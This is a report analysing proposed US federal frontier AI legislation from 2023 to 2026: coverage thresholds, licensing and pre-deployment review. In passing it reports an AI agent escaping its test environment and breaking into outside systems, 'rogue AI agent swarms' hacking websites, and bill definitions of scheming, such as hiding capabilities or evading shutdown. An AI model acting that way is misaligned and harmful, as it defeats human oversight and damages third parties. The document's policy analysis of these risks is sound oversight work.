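# Safeguards in proposed US federal frontier AI bills, 2023 to 2026

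## The proposals and how far each one got

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have written proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, which most of the proposals call frontier models. Nine of the proposals cover the subject broadly. Two senators published the earliest, a short outline of a licensing system, in September 2023. The latest ones, from the first days of December 2026, would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Sponsors introduced four of the nine as bills, and Congress had enacted none by early December 2026.

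### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. One such model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a long series of actions on a computer, unlike a system with a single job, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that has broad training data, is designed for general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. "Near the limit" would be too vague for a statute, since the limit keeps moving and people disagree about where it lies. The bill uses computing power as a proxy for capability because a developer can count operations long before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Most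 of the other bills also rely on a compute threshold.

Legislators began with a broader category than frontier AI. In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released an outline while leading the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In the text from Blumenthal's office, one licensing system covers both "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The outline also covers deepfakes, children's use of AI and export controls.

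Seven months later, four other senators proposed something narrower. Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-R.I.), Jerry Moran (R-Kan.) and Angus King (I-Maine) published what they called the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, gives two reasons for the narrow scope. Experts in government, industry and universities believed that advanced AI could one day help people build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators also did not want new rules to make American companies lose their lead over foreign rivals, so the safeguards would apply only to the very largest and most advanced models. These concerns were forecasts, since the senators described their target as models that nobody had yet developed.

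By the summer of 2026, sponsors were citing events that had already happened. When six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of them, Erin Houchin (R-Ind.), said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites, in a letter obtained by Solender (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In 2024 the worry had been mostly about people misusing a model. Now it was also about loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users and they cannot readily stop it.

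The argument about cost remained after the change. Scott Franklin (R-Fla.), another FRONTIER Act sponsor, praised the bill for reaching only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaving startups alone. This reason is somewhat different from danger, and the two could cover different companies, because a small firm could in principle end up with a dangerous model.

### Outlines, drafts and bills

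A bill begins when a member introduces it in the House or the Senate. It then goes to the committee or committees that handle its subject. To advance the bill, a committee holds a markup, where members propose amendments and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. The full chamber votes next, and then the other chamber. The two chambers settle any differences between their versions, and the president signs or vetoes the result. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes, as Solender points out, so a bill that only one party supports rarely passes.

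Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill still unfinished at the end lapses. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number, and earlier committee votes do not carry over. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so pending bills have about four weeks left.

The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a small bill, would have set up a federal center for AI research and safety testing. It moved quickly at first, but that did not guarantee its passage. According to CongressDocket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), its sponsors introduced it on 9 September 2024, it went to the House Science Committee the same day, and the committee reported it two days later. The record lists no later action.

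Several of the frontier proposals never entered this process. A legislative framework is an outline that its sponsors publish without bill text, and it can leave open questions that a statute has to settle. The 2023 outline calls for "an independent oversight body" but does not specify which department would house it, how large a model must be to need a license, or the penalty for not having one. A discussion draft is full bill text that sponsors release for comment before formally introducing anything. Drafts are easy to mistake for bills because they follow the same template. The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) carries the standard wording that Representative Obernolte "introduced the following bill", but the spaces for the bill number, committee and purpose are blank.

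### The nine broad proposals

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D-Conn.), Hawley (R-Mo.) | Framework | Publication |
| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Sens. Romney (R-Utah), Reed (D-R.I.), Moran (R-Kan.), King (I-Maine) | Framework | Publication; basis of the Romney bill |
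| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 (the Romney bill) | The same four and Sen. Hassan (D-N.H.) | Bill | Introduction; lapsed in January 2025 |
| 29 September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Bill | Introduction; sponsors sought a floor vote in September 2026 |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R-Calif.), Trahan (D-Mass.) | Discussion draft | Release for comment; source of the FRONTIER Act |
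| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Bill | Referral to two House committees; Trahan issued a revision in November |
| September 2026 | Senate "duty of care" draft | Senate negotiators | Unpublished draft | Negotiation |
| 19 November and 2 December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D-Calif.), Maloy (R-Utah), Beyer (D-Va.) | Outline, then discussion draft | Release for comment |
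| 3 December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D-Calif.) | Bill | Introduction |

None of the nine proposals is known to have won a vote in committee or in a full chamber. But most are part of a longer effort in which the same people came back with a more developed text.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline called for a licensing body and a long list of consumer protections. The bill they introduced in September 2025 was much narrower. It would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers could not deploy a system until they met the program's requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Almost a year later, the two senators were still asking the leadership to schedule a vote.

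Romney's group moved faster but still ran out of time. The four senators sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group in April 2024 and took public comments until 17 May. By December they had turned it into a bill and gained a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In the announcement from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney called the bill a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration". That was realistic, since the 118th Congress had only weeks left and Romney was about to retire from the Senate.

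Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the main effort in the House. They released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment from industry, researchers and the public, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), which grew out of the larger package and deals only with frontier models. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

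The FRONTIER Act then stalled. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, both on 23 July. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam (D-Va.), wanted a markup in September. He also hoped to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in mid-September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election.

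Trahan released her revised version after the election, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. Two FRONTIER Acts are now in circulation, and only the older one has Republican sponsors.

Of the nine proposals, the Senate draft of September 2026 is the hardest to describe accurately. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. This was probably the same text that Reuters described a few days later in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). According to Reuters, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting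 a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Stan was summarizing Reuters, which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, so the two reports share the same sources. Hashim and colleagues did not include this draft when they counted the serious frontier bills in early December.

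The three they did count were the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November, and Beyer said then that they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, in coordination with the relevant committees (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft followed on 2 December, and Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Targeted News Service carried both releases.

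The timing makes more sense in light of the next Congress, since nobody could expect to pass a major bill in the last month of a session, especially one that is still a draft. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and most of the sponsors of the three texts are Democrats. They can reintroduce their bills from the majority, after receiving several weeks of comments.

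### Narrower bills

Bills with more modest aims have gone further. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The committee recorded the vote as 29 to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would write into law the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

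The same committee had approved two other bills in September 2024, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The Department of Energy AI Act dealt with that department's AI research. Under the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, the government would have supported voluntary reporting of AI security and safety incidents. Both bills lapsed with the 118th Congress. So did the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senators John Thune (R-S.D.) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) introduced in November 2023. It would have set transparency and certification duties for AI systems in high-stakes uses.

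Three more measures arrived in 2026:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
- A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
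- A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

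## Which models and developers would be covered

By July 2026, sponsors had published full text for four of the nine proposals, and all four set the compute threshold at 10^26 training operations. They differ a good deal in the other conditions a model or its developer must meet before the law would apply.

The simplest rule is in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained using more than 10^26 operations. The bill sets no revenue floor and does not require the system to be general-purpose, so it would cover a weather model trained with that much compute as well as a chatbot. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A startup that heavily reworked a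 large model released by another company could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it.

The Romney bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), further limits coverage to models that users in the United States can access and that are either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model counts as its developer.

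Coverage under the two House texts also depends on the size of the company. In the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a firm had to have more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that state laws on frontier AI set no such floor and use revenue only to identify "large" developers. The floor left a gap, because a laboratory funded by investors and earning little revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having any obligations as a frontier developer.

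The FRONTIER Act removed that floor. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and adds two higher tiers with heavier duties. Representative Franklin defended this design, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

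| Text | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, December 2024 | Over 10^26 operations; general-purpose, or designed for CBRN or cyber outputs; accessible in the United States | Anyone who develops, trains or fine-tunes one |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Frontier: over $50 million revenue in the previous calendar year. Large: over $500 million |
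| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Frontier: no size test. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

Which models the newest proposals would cover is harder to determine. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act outline as a set of rules for frontier models but gave no numerical threshold. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, but not their thresholds.

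### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula includes only those active parameters.

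Suppose a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters is trained on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly under the threshold. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. Both House texts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model during this later stage. The Romney bill refers to the "total quantity" of compute, which suggests the same result. The Risk Evaluation Act does not address whether later training counts.

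The Romney bill's compute threshold also applies to specialized models, and the same formula suggests that the bill's clause on these models would cover few of them. A biology model with 40 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the threshold.

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model above the threshold. Over the past 36 months, Alder had $8 billion in revenue and spent $20 billion on AI development. It meets both tests for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, so it would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization in addition to its other duties. Birch, which has no real product yet, took in $30 million, $15 million of it last year, and spent $12 billion of its investors' money.

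Birch's spending is above the "very large" threshold, but each tier requires both the revenue and the spending, and Birch's revenue is too low even for the "large" tier. It would stay in the bottom tier, where it would have to report safety incidents and file a report on each model it releases, but would not have to publish a safety framework. If a new customer paid it $25 million, its revenue would reach $55 million, and it would become a large developer on the first day of the next month. It could not become a very large developer until its revenue passed $5 billion.

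The July bill therefore closed only part of the gap. The June draft would not have covered Birch at all, and most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would not apply to it. Revenue is a sensible measure of which companies can afford to comply, but it misses companies like Birch, which can afford an auditor if it can spend $12 billion on AI.

The spending test is harder to avoid. It counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company books it, so spreading an expense over several years in its accounts would not lower the figure. The revenue and spending of affiliates also count. However, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it would matter for any laboratory inside a larger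 corporation.

### Who may move the threshold

A fixed number in a statute goes out of date, and each text deals with this differently.

The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Secretary of Energy write a rule redefining an advanced system in any way, even without mentioning compute. The new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which goes through the same steps as a bill. The Romney bill would give the executive branch even less power. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes, based on models' CBRN and cyber capabilities, and Congress could ignore them. The Great American AI Act draft is similar, with yearly recommendations from the director of CAISI starting by January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

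Only the FRONTIER Act would let an official change the coverage thresholds without a vote in Congress. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise but not lower the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the decision with its reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

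The bill also directs the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. If developers need less compute each year to build a dangerous model, the threshold should come down, but the Under Secretary can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

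### Compute as a proxy for danger

The main objection to compute thresholds in general is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year (a hypothetical rate chosen for simple arithmetic). The example model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Three years later, a developer could match it with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the threshold, and none of the four texts would cover the new model.

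A capable model can also stay below the training-compute threshold in other ways. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and none of the four texts expressly adds the large model's compute to the small one's total. Models also tend to do better on hard problems when they get more computing time per answer, which is not training compute.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only needs to cover the first dangerous models, not all of them. Efficiency gains help the biggest developers too, so a new capability will usually appear first in a model trained with an enormous amount of compute. By the time a small firm can reproduce it, the government will have had a few years of reports and tests to learn from. This is a good reply if the law is meant to give the government early warning, but a much weaker one if it is meant to prevent a disaster, since someone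 who wants help with a pathogen can use the small firm's model instead of the original.

The disagreement is partly about the threshold's purpose. The threshold should rise as ordinary models grow past 10^26 if the law is meant to cover only the leading developers, but fall if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. The FRONTIER Act's criteria describe a fixed level of danger, yet the power it grants to raise but not lower the threshold suits a law aimed at the leading developers.

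A bill could instead define covered models by what they can do, as the Romney bill's recommendations to Congress might eventually have done. But a developer would then have to test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether the law applied, which would give it a reason not to test thoroughly. A compute threshold avoids this problem. It works best as a way to decide which developers to examine, with the examination then establishing whether a model is dangerous.

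There is a case for a threshold that officials can raise or lower, because covering a harmless model creates some paperwork, while missing a dangerous one could do much more harm. Opponents would probably argue that a fixed threshold is more predictable. An official who could lower the threshold could bring startups under federal oversight without a vote in Congress, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promoted the bill partly on the grounds that it would leave startups alone.

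### Which harms count

The Romney bill has the narrowest list of risks. Its safety office would oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and the bill's findings are about terrorists and hostile states misusing a model. A model's escape from its developer's control would be covered only if it related to one of those threats, although the office could study other risks and report on them to Congress.

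The House texts add the model's own conduct. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
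- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

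Small changes from the June draft could decide cases. The draft covered help with CBRN weapons but not with cyber weapons, so using a model to write destructive malware might have fallen outside it. The draft also lacked the words "single incident", which are in the FRONTIER Act and, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, in the state laws. Suppose a model acting alone swindles a million people out of $2,000 each over a year. Both texts list theft by false pretense. Under the draft, the total loss of $2 billion would count, but under the FRONTIER Act a court would have to decide whether a year of separate thefts is one incident.

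The Risk Evaluation Act has the broadest list of incidents and sets no minimum amount of harm. An "adverse AI incident" can be a loss of control, a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon, or a threat to critical infrastructure. It can also be a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The bill separately lists scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its capabilities or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism. Failed attempts also count as incidents.

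Parts of the definition are very loose. One form of losing control is behavior "contrary to its instruction or programming", which would literally include a chatbot writing three paragraphs when the user asked for one. This matters less than it would in a criminal statute, because the definition is mostly used to determine what the Department of Energy tests for. Still, it would be far easier for a tester to estimate how often a model deceives its operators than to estimate its effect on the labor market.

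### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their newest models internally for some time before release, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that use. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an agent running on two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

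Both Senate bills define "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so internal use alone is not deployment under either. The Risk Evaluation Act would partly make up for this by requiring developers to take part in the federal testing program from the moment they take steps to begin a training run. The Romney bill also counts someone who starts a training run as a developer, but it covers only models accessible to users in the United States, and it is unclear whether a company's own employees are "users".

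The FRONTIER Act covers internal use directly, though less fully for small developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. For very large developers, the independent verifier's assessment would also cover internal use. A developer in the lowest tier, like Birch, would have to report a safety incident involving an internal model, but would not have to publish anything about the model until releasing it.

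Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test a model before the company uses it internally and before it releases the model to the public, according to Hashim and colleagues.

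## Licensing and approval before release

Short of a ban, the strictest rule a law can set for a frontier model is to require government approval before release. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed such a rule in 2023, as did Senator Schiff in December 2026. Under the Romney bill, which came between them, a developer could release a model unless an official forbade it. If the government did nothing, the developer could go ahead under the Romney bill but would have to keep waiting under the other two.

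### The 2023 licensing outline

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular risky uses of AI and did not want a new agency.

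*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the political climate has shifted since OpenAI openly advocated licensing. The Trump administration has focused on winning a race with China and removing regulation it considers burdensome.

The outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published four months after the hearing follows Altman's suggestion fairly closely. Developers would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit companies that applied for a license, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body's staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, because regulators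 who hope for jobs in the industry may be lenient with companies. The body would also run a public database of models and incidents, and report on AI's effects on the economy, including employment.

All four license conditions concern what a company has in place rather than how its model performs. A developer with an excellent testing program would meet the testing condition even if its tests showed that a new model gives usable advice on making nerve agents. The outline contains no standard for refusing a license, so either Congress would have had to write one into the statute or the oversight body would have had to set its own.

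It is also unclear whether each company or each model would need a license. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" suggests one license per company, as with a bank, so a company in good standing could release new models without separate approval. But registering information about each model is closer to how the FDA treats medicines, where every new product needs its own approval. The outline also doesn't specify whether a developer would need the license before training a model, before releasing it, or before letting its own staff use it.

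These gaps are normal in a two-page statement of intent, but they mean that supporters of "the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan" could have had very different laws in mind. The senators' 2025 bill instead proposed an Energy Department testing program and left licensing as a possibility for later. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute worried about superintelligence, notes that Congress would receive a recommendation on permanent federal oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing.

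### How the Romney framework lost its license

The April 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would also have required developers of the largest models to obtain a license before release. To get one, a developer would have had to pass an evaluation of its safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The senators suggested tiers that would let a developer release a low-risk model without restrictions, even as open weights (the model's parameters, published for anyone to download), but limit the deployment of a riskier model. They left open whether an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency would run the system.

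By December the senators had chosen Commerce and dropped both the license and the tiers. Under the bill as printed, developers could release a model without permission unless a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety forbade it. The president would appoint the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent, and the appointee would need national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year.

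The bill is worse without the framework's tiers, which would have let an official who was worried about open weights allow a model on the company's own servers but refuse permission to publish it. The bill mentions only a prohibition on deployment. It does not provide for conditional approval, though an official might still reach a compromise informally by explaining what would have to change before a second review.

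### The Romney bill's review, step by step

Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would design an evaluation for developers to run before deployment. It would measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with having no access to a covered frontier model.

A hypothetical test might give 100 biology graduates a month and an internet connection, and give another 100 the same plus the new model. If 4 people in the first group and 15 in the second produced a workable plan for growing a dangerous pathogen, the model would have raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. If only 5 in the second group had succeeded, the difference could easily be chance. The bill does not specify how large an increase is too large. The Under Secretary would write standard rubrics for judging whether a model has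 "sufficient safeguards" and send them to Congress.

The baseline excludes all covered models, including those already on the market. If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a model above the threshold, anyone in the United States could download it. If an American developer then built a model with the same abilities, the official could forbid it even though it added nothing to what people could already get. One argument for the exclusion is that without it, each developer could excuse its model by pointing to the last one, but the American company could fairly object. Models below the threshold do count toward the baseline, so as they improve, a covered model has to be more dangerous to stand out.

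The developer runs the evaluation, sends the results to the Under Secretary and gives written notice that it wants to deploy. The government does not have to run its own tests, but it can demand any additional materials it considers necessary for a review. These might include access to the model, although the bill does not mention access. A developer that tested with little effort would get a reassuring result, so the value of the evaluation would depend heavily on how precisely the official had specified the test.

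After receiving the notice, the Under Secretary "may initiate a review" but doesn't have to, so the office could let every model through without one. In a review, the office assesses the results against the rubrics, decides whether the developer has done enough to stop dangerous outputs, and checks that the developer has complied with the rest of the act. The office has 90 days from the date it accepts the notice. No deadline applies to acceptance, so the office could gain time by delaying it.

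If the review finds insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the Under Secretary may, but need not, prohibit deployment. The bill makes this power conditional on the official notifying the developer of the finding within five days of completing the review, so a later notice would probably rule out a prohibition. The developer is entitled to an explanation. It can then submit new materials and ask for another review, which the office must carry out, with priority, within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. This appeal is not independent, because the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary. This part of the bill does not mention the courts, though developers could probably challenge a final decision under general administrative law.

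Suppose Alder, the larger of the two invented companies in the earlier example, gives notice on 1 March and the office accepts it that day. The review has to end by 29 May, and Alder has its answer by early June. If the office rejects the model and Alder immediately asks for a second review, that review runs until about the end of August. If Alder loses again and appeals, the Secretary's decision comes in early December. The whole process takes about nine months, not counting time Alder spends fixing the model.

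The office could not require developers to evaluate models for risks outside the five categories. It could test whether a model can break into a computer network, because that is a cyber risk, but it would have trouble justifying a test of whether the model deceives its operators. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since an office that can forbid a release could do a lot of harm if it also tested a model's politics. But Congress could have excluded political tests and still covered loss of control.

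### Whether the developer has to wait

The Romney bill does not require a developer to hold a model back during a review. It bans deployment only of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. The developer must evaluate the model and give notice before release, but the bill sets no minimum time between notice and release, so a developer could give notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday.

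This might not matter much if Alder runs the model on its own servers. The bill's definition of deployment includes providing access, so a prohibition in late May would probably require Alder to switch the service off. It matters a great deal if Alder releases the weights openly, which the definition also covers, because thousands of people could have copies by late May and no order to Alder would get them back.

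The Secretary of Commerce could close the gap by regulation. The bill lets the Secretary set timelines for the notice and the evaluation, and a rule that developers give notice 90 days before release would fit within that power. But the bill does not require such a rule, and a Secretary who disliked delaying American companies could decline to write one. The gap looks like an oversight, since the bill calls the procedure "pre-deployment review". A sentence barring release until the review period ended would have fixed it.

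A second gap concerns dangers discovered late. The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, and can start a first review only after someone who wants to deploy it gives notice. If researchers discovered seven months after release that a model could design a new toxin, the 90 days would be over, and the Under Secretary would have no clear way to reopen the case unless the developer gave notice of a new version.

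The bill is therefore much weaker than its reputation as a licensing bill suggests. It would give the government information about every covered model before release, but its power to forbid release would work well only against a developer willing to wait. Congress could at least see whether the office was using that power, because the Under Secretary's annual report would have to give the number of reviews and their outcomes.

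### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff's bill returns to licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the government, would assess the models. Schiff's office described the bill in a press release carried by Targeted News Service as oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

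The approval applies to the model, not the company, so even a developer with a spotless record would need a decision on each new model and could not lawfully release one that the regulator refused. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime. They do not give the time limit for a decision or explain how a developer could appeal. Those details matter more under a licensing regime than under the Romney bill, because an official can keep a model off the market by not deciding on its application.

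Schiff had been moving in this direction for months. In a September newsletter post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and argued that legislation was necessary to bind every company. The December bill goes well beyond that proposal because it gives a regulator the power of approval, while the monitors would only evaluate and report.

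Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration had strongly opposed regulation, but its position changed during 2026. LawAI, a research organization that studies AI law, reports that the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber abilities before deployment. Senior officials also considered a mandatory licensing regime modeled on the FDA. On 12 June the administration took the unprecedented step of using export controls because of concerns about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

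Supporters of a statute can reasonably argue that if the executive branch is going to stop some models anyway, developers are better off with published criteria and a right of appeal than with a phone call from an official. That leaves open how strict the criteria should be, and someone who thinks the administration has overreached will not want Congress to make the practice permanent.

| | 2023 outline | Romney bill | MONITOR Act |
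|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Independent oversight body | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who assesses the model | Developer, with audits by the oversight body | Developer, using a government-designed evaluation | Independent verification organizations |
| Effect of official silence | No license, so no lawful operation | Developer may release | Developer may not release |

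### Who should decide, and who can afford it

The main argument for requiring approval is that a company's incentives make it a poor judge of whether its own model is too dangerous to sell, especially when it has spent heavily on the model and its rivals are about to release theirs. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment, but did not explicitly ask for licensing.

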